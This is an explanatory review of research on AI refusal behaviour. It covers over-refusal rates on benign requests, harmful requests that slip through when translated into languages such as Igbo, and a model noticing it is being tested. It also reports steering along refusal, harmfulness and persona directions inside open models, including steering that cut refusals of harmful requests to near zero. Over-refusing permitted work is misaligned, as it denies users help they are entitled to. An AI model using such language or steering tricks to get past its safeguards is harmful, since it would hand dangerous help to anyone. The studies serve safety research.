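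A model can become better at refusing harmful requests without over-refusing more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gives harmful replies to harmful requests and has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the older trade-off on a set of coding tests about cybersecurity, where Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often.

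Some models now very rarely refuse benign requests on their developer's own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on another of Anthropic's reports, gives Claude Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate as 0.23%, or about one benign request in 435. Wording and topic therefore make almost no difference to whether this model refuses the benign requests in that set. But the remaining refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so the average probably understates the rate for someone who works on one of these topics.

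The 0.23% refusal rate is far below the roughly 60% that Pattison and colleagues found when the rule was bad and the knowledge was safe. They tested different models and counted deflections as refusals, but the gap is probably mainly due to the requests. A set of benign requests can show that alarming words rarely trigger refusals, but it doesn't show how a model responds when a user openly asks for help breaking a landlord's rule. People disagree about whether such a request is harmless, and a developer who thought it harmful wouldn't count refusing it as a mistake.

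### Replies that contain no harmful help

Graders of safety tests often check only whether a reply is harmful. But a reply can be harmless because the model refused, misunderstood the request or produced gibberish. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows how much this difference matters when people use models in languages other than English.

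Nawal and colleagues gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page. A model first decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, then wrote an answer. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the required answer separately. When they translated only the request out of English, the models fetched the page 67.4% of the time on average, up from 46.9%.

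Translating a request comes close to changing only its language, because a good translation leaves the request equally harmful. A bad translation might not, so other models checked whether the translations preserved the meaning. In Igbo, one of the six other languages, the increase was 27.5 percentage points over all requests. It was still 23.3 points when Nawal and colleagues kept only the translations that passed the strictest check, so mistranslation explains little of the effect.

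To test whether the models simply fetch more pages when a request isn't in English, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful instructions with harmless requests for a summary. The four models available only through their developers' services fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The language of a harmful request therefore affects whether these models fetch the page.

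The answers are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, gave a harmful answer in 40.0% of the cases where it fetched the page for an English request, but in only 10.8% for requests in Swahili. These figures alone do not show that the model is much safer in Swahili. It fetched the page more often for Swahili requests (98.0% of the time) than for English ones (64.2%), and across the four smallest models, the harm rate dropped mainly for requests that they did not understand.

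Nawal and colleagues then used another automated judge to audit answers that had counted as non-harmful. These came from the four smallest models when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of language difficulties or wrote something generic, confused or incoherent. Counting every non-harmful answer as a refusal would therefore more than double the refusal count.

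This affects causal explanation as well as counting. "The model gave no harmful help because the request was harmful" is a plausible explanation of a genuine refusal, but it is false if the model misread the request and would have misread a harmless request in the same language too. Because the label "no harmful help" covers both cases, no choice of variables for the request will give a tidy explanation of that outcome.

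When researchers test what a model can do, a refusal can look like inability. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI identifies refusals in these tests and counts them as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model could have done. This is a sensible precaution in tests of how dangerous a model might be, but it would make no sense in tests of how helpful it is.

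Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Anthropic says the classifiers it runs alongside Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign or borderline uses. A user who sees only that a request failed may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier stopped it, even though the two could depend on different features of the request.

### How the form of a refusal varies

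Even genuine refusals differ a good deal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of refusals that draws on research into how people say no to each other. The first layer is whether the reply carries out the request fully, partly or not at all, whatever the model claims to be doing. For replies that don't carry it out, the second layer is the reason the model gives, if any, and the third is how it words the refusal.

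Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the 3,200 replies. The models did not comply in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17%, and complied partly in 4%. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter blocked the request before any reply appeared. Llama's reply about the pie, which declined to give instructions and then gave some, would probably count as partial compliance under this scheme.

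The rate of non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 47% for specialised advice, which includes medical and legal questions. An automated classifier had labelled all 200 prompts unsafe, so a yes-or-no safety label leaves out something that affects refusal. The missing variable may be severity rather than topic. Bad legal advice is usually less harmful than a murder, and a model that responded only to the degree of harm could produce the same differences. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare mild and severe requests within each topic. Some categories also had only about ten prompts, so a few unusual ones could shift the figures.

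The category also affected the form of the refusal. When refusing requests about suicide or self-harm, the models expressed sympathy most often and criticised the request least often, though they still did so in about 40% of these refusals. Refusals of requests about sex crimes and violence were the most direct and the least likely to offer any substitute help. So even if harmfulness were enough to explain whether a model refuses, we would still need the topic to explain how it refuses. This supports the earlier point that explaining several effects together can require finer variables than explaining one.

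Models' refusals also differ in the reasons they include. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, included no reason in 92%. This doesn't show that ethics caused Claude's refusals but not GPT-4o's. Two models could respond to the same features of a request and still word their refusals differently because their developers trained them on different styles of refusal.

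Refusal styles also change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A program that detected refusals by searching for apologies would have worked well on the earlier models but missed nearly every refusal by the later ones. A researcher who used it on both might wrongly conclude that models had almost stopped refusing.

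Finer labels are useful only if graders can apply them consistently, and the coarse labels are more reliable. In a check on 100 replies, two human annotators agreed every time on whether the model had complied, and GPT-5.5 matched their verdict in 95 cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and colleagues tried as a second judge, did about as well on compliance, but it found only 6 of the 20 refusals in which the humans said the model had recommended a morally better course of action.

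### Different networks with the same refusals

We can vary one feature of a request and record the reply to learn whether refusal depends on that feature, within the range of requests we tried. But two models could give the same reply to every request in a test and still work differently inside.

One network might compute a single score for harm and refuse if the score is high. Another might have separate detectors for weapons, fraud and self-harm, and refuse if any of them responds. If a test contains only harmless requests and harmful requests about these three topics, both networks could get a perfect score. Someone could tell them apart by disabling the fraud detector, which only the second network has. That network would then answer requests about fraud but still refuse those about weapons.

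The two networks could also respond differently to a new kind of request. A request to help blackmail a colleague might get a high harm score from the first network but activate none of the three detectors in the second. How we should expect a network to respond to untested requests therefore depends on which variables it uses internally.

A larger test gives better evidence, but mostly about requests like those already in it. When Li and colleagues repeated their study on 13 of the models with 262 prompts, 124 of them new, the models refused in almost the same styles as before. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on a few particular prompts. But the new prompts were harmful requests of the same general kind, and the repeated study would not have revealed the effect of language that Nawal and colleagues found.

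Being tested can also be a background condition that affects how a model responds. When OpenAI gave Astra a large set of coding tasks from the company's own past work, the model's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% of the original sessions, which came from several models. The tasks weren't harmful requests, so we can't tell from these figures whether recognising a test changes how often Astra refuses. If it does, a refusal rate measured in a test could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use, even if the requests were the same ones that users send.

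## Interventions on the internal representations behind refusal

Different networks can refuse exactly the same requests, so researchers have to look at the activations to find out which variables lead to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models. This direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, a coming refusal, or something else that usually goes with both, so the finding doesn't establish that these models have one variable for "the request is harmful".

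Researchers usually find such a direction by running the model on harmful and harmless requests, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. If a network had only two activations, with averages of (5, 4) for the harmful requests and (2, 0) for the harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Chat models refuse most of the harmful requests in these sets and answer most of the harmless ones, so the difference combines the effect of a request being harmful with the effect of the model refusing it.

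Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length one, they calculate it by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6, and that of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is almost always close to 0.

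### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal at two points in the text. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that follow it. A chat program adds these markers to show that the user's turn has ended and the reply should begin. The network can draw on the whole request at both points. The study covered three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, in versions with 7 or 8 billion weights.

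The informative requests are the harmless ones that a model refuses and the harmful ones that it answers. Llama 3, for instance, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about a type of investment. The models also answered some harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the activations for these two kinds of request were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones.

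At the last token of the request, the unusual cases grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model had answered were mostly closer to the harmful requests it had refused, and harmless requests that it had refused were mostly closer to the harmless requests it had answered. At the last marker, the cases grouped instead by whether the model had refused, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

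Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. By comparison, the average similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for the activations of refused requests and −0.14 for those of answered requests.

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them when steered along the harmfulness direction and up to 100% when steered along the refusal direction. But in Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models do use the harmfulness signal when they refuse, but that the signal is sometimes not enough. The subtraction may also have captured the relevant variable less accurately in these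 two models.

### A question that reverses the expected answer

The harmfulness direction could simply be a second way of pushing the reply towards a refusal, so these steering results don't show that it has anything to do with harm. Similarly, a wire that turns on the heating might carry a temperature reading, or it might switch the boiler on directly. If the same thermostat also runs a fan when the room is hot, sending a signal through the wire will stop the fan only if the wire carries the temperature reading.

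Zhao and colleagues built a task that works like the fan. After each request, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A variable that represents harm should push the model towards "Certainly", and one that produces refusals should push it towards "No". The table shows the pattern they found in Qwen2.

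| Request | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Shifts from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Shifts from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The study reports similar results for the other models. The two directions' different effects on the answer are the study's best evidence that they are different variables, because two ways of causing the same refusal would have had the same effect.

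When Zhao and colleagues used the refusal direction to steer harmless requests away from refusal, Qwen2 tended to answer "Certainly", so the direction does affect the answer in some cases. Perhaps it controls whether a reply opens negatively or affirmatively, and refusals are just the most common replies with a negative opening. If so, "refusal" is too narrow a name for the direction.

### How closely the harmfulness direction tracks harm

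Zhao and colleagues also used the activations at the last token of the request to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The table shows how often this method was correct on requests that the models had responded to wrongly.

| Model | Harmless requests it had refused | Harmful requests it had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

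In five of the six cases, the method did better than Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. But the last column weakens the claim that models register harm and answer anyway. The claim seems to fit nearly all of Llama 2's mistakes of this kind, but only a little over half of Llama 3's and Qwen2's. In the remaining cases, the activations looked more like those for harmless requests, so the network may not have registered the harm. Some of these requests may also be borderline, since many came from a dataset that includes categories of requests that models often answer.

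Under some jailbreaks, too, the activations still indicated harm but no longer indicated refusal. Under others, which rephrase the request persuasively, the activations sometimes stopped indicating harm as well. The same behavior, answering a harmful request, can therefore have two different explanations inside the network.

There may also be more than one harmfulness variable. When Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other kinds. The corresponding average for the refusal directions was 0.89. Steering also worked best when the harmfulness direction matched the kind of harm in the request.

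### From kinds of harm to a shared refusal

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests whether variables for particular kinds of harm lead to a shared variable for refusal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes a list of activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own direction. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts in which it is most active.

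Yeo and colleagues studied a small Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they selected the features that seemed to contribute most to refusals. They used the term "refusal features" for the features selected for all seven kinds (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and treated the others as harm features.

They then suppressed the harm features, and the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. As a control, they suppressed random feature sets that were a hundred times larger, and the activity fell by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also reduced the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I am sorry", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

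The experiment is good evidence that the first group of features affects the second. It is weaker evidence that the first group represents harm and the second refusal, because of how Yeo and colleagues sorted the features. A feature for harm in general would probably contribute to refusals of all seven kinds, so the method would count it as a refusal feature.

The harm features may also respond to words rather than to harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that these features often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt. A feature that is active on "bomb" will help the model refuse a request about pipe bombs, but it may also be active when someone asks about bath bombs.

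Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that weights a model relied on to write one kind of harmful text, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. Models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks after losing the use of these weights. The ability to produce harmful text therefore seems partly shared across kinds of harm, but this does not show that the ability to recognise harm is shared too.

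These results bear on whether "harmful" groups distinct variables together, as "red or tickled" does for the pigeon. If Yeo and colleagues are right, the answer depends on the part of the network. A change early in the network could affect the features for weapons but not those for fraud, whereas a later change to the shared features would affect refusals of both kinds.

### The same harm in six languages

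In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They asked why a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in another language. The model might fail to detect the harm, or might detect it and still not refuse.

The experiment used 100 pairs of malicious and benign requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a middle layer, the harm directions for the five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. A simple classifier identified the language from that layer's activations only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% near the start of the network and 96% at the end. The middle of the network therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages.

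Kompella and Mahajan also measured how the activations differed between replies that refused and replies that complied. This difference was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.1. Its length grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, the last layer.

To test whether the harm direction affects refusal, Kompella and Mahajan took harmful Indian-language requests that Sarvam-30B had answered and added the direction at every step while the model wrote its reply. The model then refused 65% of these requests, but only 4% of benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. When the harm direction was added only once, its effect faded within a few layers and never reached the output. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so part of the effect may depend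 on what it has already written. Kompella and Mahajan caution that other models may work differently.

The harm variable in the middle layers is broad, like thrombosis in the explanation of embolisms, because it can lead to refusal in several languages. But it cannot fully explain refusal, because the network is more likely to answer the same harmful request in Hindi than in English, even if it represents the request as harmful in both languages.

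Two further findings may help to explain this. First, the difference between the network's representations of harmful and benign requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages. A variable that only records whether the network detected harm would omit this difference in size. Second, each layer of the network has 128 specialised parts, or "experts", and passes each token through a few of them. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network, but hardly at all at the end. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this may cause the gap but do not show that it does.

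Sarvam-30B's refusal direction clearly distinguished refusals from other replies, but adding it produced at most one refusal in five attempts. Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction, by contrast, was more effective than their harmfulness direction. Sarvam-30B's refusal direction is therefore more like information that can be decoded from a model's activations but has little effect on its output. The two studies used different kinds of model, and five attempts are too few to say much about why the results differ.

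### Why one variable can control whether a model refuses but not how

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

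Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction on the same 200 requests, half harmful and half benign. They had chosen the requests so that each model, without steering, refused 50% of the harmful ones and 50% of the benign ones. The table gives the refusal rates after steering for three of the categories, with the harmful requests first.

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
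|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

The two rates in each cell are almost the same. Steering therefore made the models refuse more often without making them any better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act like a single control knob for refusal.

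Most of these figures are close to 100%, which may make the directions look more alike than they are. When a model refuses everything, its refusal rate can't show differences between directions. The results for the incomplete-requests direction are more informative because two of the models still answered many requests. In Llama, refusals of harmful and benign requests still rose about equally with this direction. In Qwen, it had almost no effect at the strength in the table.

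The directions did affect the wording of the refusals. Steering along the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it was not human. The direction from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and several directions from safety datasets produced moral judgments or disclaimers.

We can see how this is possible in an invented network with three activations. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first activation is above 2. The second makes a refusal mention safety, and the third makes it ask for more information. Safety refusals go with the direction (1, 1, 0) and requests for clarification with (1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these two directions is 0.5, which is typical of those that Joad and colleagues found. If we start from (0, 0, 0), adding five times the first direction gives (5, 5, 0) and adding five times the second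 gives (5, 0, 5). The model refuses in both cases, but it mentions safety in the first and asks for more information in the second.

Given the first activation, the other two are irrelevant to whether this model refuses but still relevant to how it refuses. A proportional explanation of whether it refuses can therefore leave them out, but one of how it refuses cannot.

Joad and colleagues also found, using sparse autoencoders, a small core of features active across the refusal categories and a larger number specific to one or a few of them. Steering with ten refusal features for a category had much the same effect as steering with the category's original direction, while random features had much weaker effects.

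However, the similarity between the directions may partly come from how Joad and colleagues computed them. For most categories, they subtracted the average activations for the same pool of benign requests, which alone can make directions look similar. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the benign pool are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each pair has a cosine similarity of 0. Subtracting the third from each of the others gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine similarity is also 0.5. The similarities are therefore weak evidence for a common refusal variable, and the steering results are better evidence.

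Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce refusals, but not whether refusals depend on it. To test that, Joad and colleagues removed the main safety direction, and the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. The researchers conclude that these refusals rely on additional components.

That may be right, but our invented network would give a similar result. Removing the component along the safety direction from (5, 5, 0) gives (0, 0, 0), and the model no longer refuses. Doing the same to (5, 0, 5) gives (2.5, −2.5, 5). The first activation is still above 2, so the model still refuses. A single variable controls all the model's refusals, but the safety direction was only an imperfect measure of it.

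### Ambiguity, ignorance and values

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons for not answering a question. The question can be ambiguous, ask about something the model doesn't know, or conflict with human values. For each reason, they built 64 pairs of requests from shared templates and used them to compute a direction. In one pair, both questions ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one includes the year 2006 to identify which film of that name it means.

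In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most effective directions for ambiguity and lack of knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16. The similarity was 0.19 for lack of knowledge and values, and 0.09 for ambiguity and values. These directions were much less alike than those in Joad and colleagues' study, but steering along the knowledge or values direction still changed how often the model declined to answer for all three reasons. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often it declined ambiguous questions and questions it could not answer from its own knowledge, but not questions of value.

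Itai and colleagues conclude from these cross-effects that the directions share a component. The size of that component can't explain the whole pattern, because cosine similarity is symmetric and the effects are not. The asymmetry must also depend on how later parts of the network use the activations.

The cross-effects also make it harder to interpret the values direction as a variable for harm. In one example, a user asked who played a nonexistent character in a film. Without steering, the model's answer expressed uncertainty. When Itai and colleagues steered the model away from the values direction, it made up an actress. The question was harmless, so the direction must affect something more general, such as how readily the model answers.

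### Persona as a background condition

Refusal can also depend on variables that have little to do with the request. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant and instructions not to be. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5, so the two directions were far from exactly opposite.

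Nevertheless, when Zhong and Li steered the models towards the compliant persona, refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not restore Llama's refusals, but adding it at later layers restored some. Zhong and Li conclude that the network still computes the refusal signal, and that the persona determines whether the signal affects the reply.

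Their main evidence is that Llama's refusal rate returned to 97% when they removed the persona component, while removing a random direction left it at 2%. But they removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the steering. The results at later layers are more informative. Removing the component two layers later brought the rate back to 86%, and four layers later to 50%. The effect of the steering therefore depends on the persona direction for at least a couple of layers after the one where it is applied.

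These experiments suggest that "harmful requests cause refusals" holds only while the persona variable stays within some range, much as smoke sets off an alarm only if the battery is charged. They don't show how often this matters. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much the persona variable changes in ordinary conversations and whether refusals change with it.

### Comparison sets that differ in more than harm

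All of these directions depend on the examples researchers compare. If the harmful requests are mostly commands, such as "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock", and the harmless ones are mostly questions, the difference between the averages will reflect grammatical form as well as harm.

Suppose harm changes a network's activations by (1, 0) and phrasing a request as a command changes them by (0, 2). If 90% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones are commands, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests is (1, 0.6 × 2) = (1, 1.2). Calling this a harmfulness direction would be wrong, because its cosine similarity is 0.64 with the change due to harm and 0.77 with the change due to command phrasing. In an informal test posted on an online forum, which varied harm and grammatical form separately in 20 sets of sentences, a direction built from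 stock refusal and compliance phrases responded mainly to form in all nine models.

Itai and colleagues reduced this problem by building pairs from shared templates. Directions from these pairs had larger effects than directions from independently collected sets of requests, which suggests that the independent sets had introduced irrelevant differences. But they tested both kinds on requests from those same templates, which probably gave the matched pairs an advantage.

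Harmful and harmless requests can differ in more than harm even when they share a template. In one of their pairs, the harmful request asks for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, and the harmless one asks for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. Because the topics differ, the resulting direction could partly distinguish locks from meals. A pair about getting into one's own car and into a neighbour's would come closer to changing only the harm.

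It is hard to say how far this affects Zhao and colleagues' results. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so their harmfulness direction may well include other differences. But if the direction captured only whether a request was phrased as a command, it would be hard to explain why steering along it made Qwen2 call harmless requests harmful when asked about harm.

### Steering into unusual states

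Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, is an ambiguous intervention because it may change them in a way that no request would. For example, we can increase the activations' component along the harmfulness direction by sending a more harmful request or by adding the direction inside the network. The two methods may have different effects because they change the rest of the activations differently.

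Some of the studies show this problem clearly. Zhong and Li found that persona steering cut Llama's refusals from 97% to 2%, but they classed 56% of its replies as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly compliant. Llama therefore did not fully comply with all of the other 98% of requests. In another condition, one automated judge classed 98% of Llama's replies as unsafe, while a second counted fewer than 1% as successful attacks.

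Kompella and Mahajan tried to produce refusals by amplifying a component in Sarvam-30B's last layer. They got no clean refusals, but the model began to repeat fragments of text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary writing, rose 24-fold. Itai and colleagues excluded the early layers from their analysis because steering there often made the text incoherent.

A random direction is a useful control because it shows whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. It does not show whether the successful direction left the network in a normal state. To test that, researchers could check whether the activations after steering resemble those that real requests produce, and whether smaller changes have proportionally smaller effects.

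The studies are also small in other ways. Joad and colleagues computed each direction from 32 requests that called for refusal and 32 benign ones. All the models have openly available weights, which outside researchers need for these experiments, and most have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger models, in which the refusal categories might be easier to separate. Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof that a network can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Other networks may mix the two or represent them in other ways.

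## When a simple causal model is true of a network

Steering experiments can show that a direction inside a network affects whether the network refuses a request. The claim that "the network works out whether a request is harmful, and refuses if it is" goes further, because it describes several variables and how they depend on one another. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple account like this is true of a complicated system. Roughly, the account is true if intervening on the system and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening on the simple account.

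### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from other variables. A neural network is a causal model in this sense. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the rules. We run a model by setting its inputs and applying the rules in order. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and running the model again.

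In a detailed model of the café that sells coffee for one euro, the variables are how many coins of each kind the customer hands over and whether she gets a coffee. In a simple model, they are the total she pays and whether she gets a coffee. Suppose we intervene on the detailed model by making her hand over two fifty-cent coins. We can run that model, see that she gets a coffee, and then add up the coins. Or we can translate the intervention into "set the total to one euro" and run the simple model. Both methods give a total of one euro and a coffee.

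If the two routes agree for every intervention that has a translation, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the detailed (low-level) model, H is the simple (high-level) one, and i is an intervention on L. The function τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H.

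The vending machine that rejects ten-cent coins fails this test. If the customer puts in ten of them, the detailed model predicts no coffee but the simple model predicts one coffee. The condition therefore rules out ambiguous interventions. We could make the simple model pass by translating only interventions that use coins the machine accepts. So a simple model is true of a system only relative to a set of interventions, just as a refusal rate is relative to a set of requests.

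### From climate data to networks

The theory began outside research on language models. In the mid-2010s, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed methods for finding coarse causal variables in detailed data. They and a colleague recovered El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, from climate data. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformations in 2017. A short survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), credits them with laying the mathematical groundwork, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern with formally introducing causal abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018).

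Beckers and Halpern gave increasingly strict definitions of abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that the strictest is constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable has its own group of fine ones. Atticus Geiger and colleagues then applied these ideas to neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that networks suit the theory better than weather, brains or economies, because researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly.

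### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. They match if each pair contains two identical objects or each contains two different ones. For example, a pair of circles matches a pair of triangles, and a circle with a square matches a star with a triangle. Chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons so far have not.

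The simple model solves the task in an obvious way, using three variables. B1 is whether the first two objects are the same, B2 is whether the last two are the same, and C is whether B1 and B2 have the same value.

The detailed model is a small network with four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers with four units each, and one output, y:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
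- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
- k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = h1 + h2 and k4 = h3 + h4
- y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4)

An output of 0 means that the pairs match, and anything above 0 means that they don't.

We can read B1 from h1 and h2. Both units are 0 if the first two inputs are the same, and one is 1 and the other 0 if they differ. We can read B2 from h3 and h4 in the same way. No variable in the simple model corresponds to the second hidden layer.

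Now suppose the input is (1, 0, 1, 1), so the first pair differs and the second does not. Only h1 is active in the first layer, so k1 and k3 are 1, and k2 and k4 are 0. The network's output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no match. The simple model gives the same result, because B1 is "different" and B2 is "same".

Next we intervene by setting B1 to "same". In the simple model, C changes to "match". In the network, the corresponding intervention sets h1 and h2 to 0. This makes every later value 0, so the network also outputs a match.

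One successful intervention isn't enough to show that the causal model is true of the network, but here we can check them all, because the rest of the network depends on the first layer only through the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. Each sum is 0 when the two members of its pair are the same and 1 when they differ, so there are only four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | k1 + k2 | 0.99(k3 + k4) | Output | Verdict |
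|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | No match |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | Match |

The simple model gives the right answer in all four cases. This depends on the minus signs in the formula for y. If the last two weights were +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, which would wrongly count as no match. The corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction*, for a larger version of the network, also subtracts these terms.

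The table covers only hidden-unit values that some input produces. No input sets h1 and h2 both to 1. If we set them to 1 ourselves, they are equal, which we might read as "same", but when the second pair is also the same, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no match. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to values that can arise from inputs, so this is not a counterexample. It shows, however, that a simple model can be exactly true of a network and still fail when steering pushes the activations into an unusual state.

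### Ignoring, grouping and merging

A constructive abstraction assigns each variable in the simple model a group of variables in the detailed model. The groups cannot overlap, and some of the detailed model's variables may belong to none of them. For each group, a function maps the values of its members to a value of the corresponding variable in the simple model. The simple model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation of the detailed model under these functions.

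Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that we can always divide this simplification into three steps:

- First, we ignore the variables that belong to no group, such as k1 to k4.
- Then we treat each group as one variable, so that h1 and h2 become a single variable with values such as (1, 0).
- Finally, we merge values of these variables. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different".

They compare the last step to the choice between "scarlet" and "red" as the explanation of the pigeon's peck.

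The claim that a model refuses harmful requests can also be stated as a simple causal model. The simplest version has only two variables, whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses. The behavioural tests in system cards provide evidence about this version. Adding a variable for whether the network has detected harm makes the claim stronger, because we then also have to find that variable inside the network.

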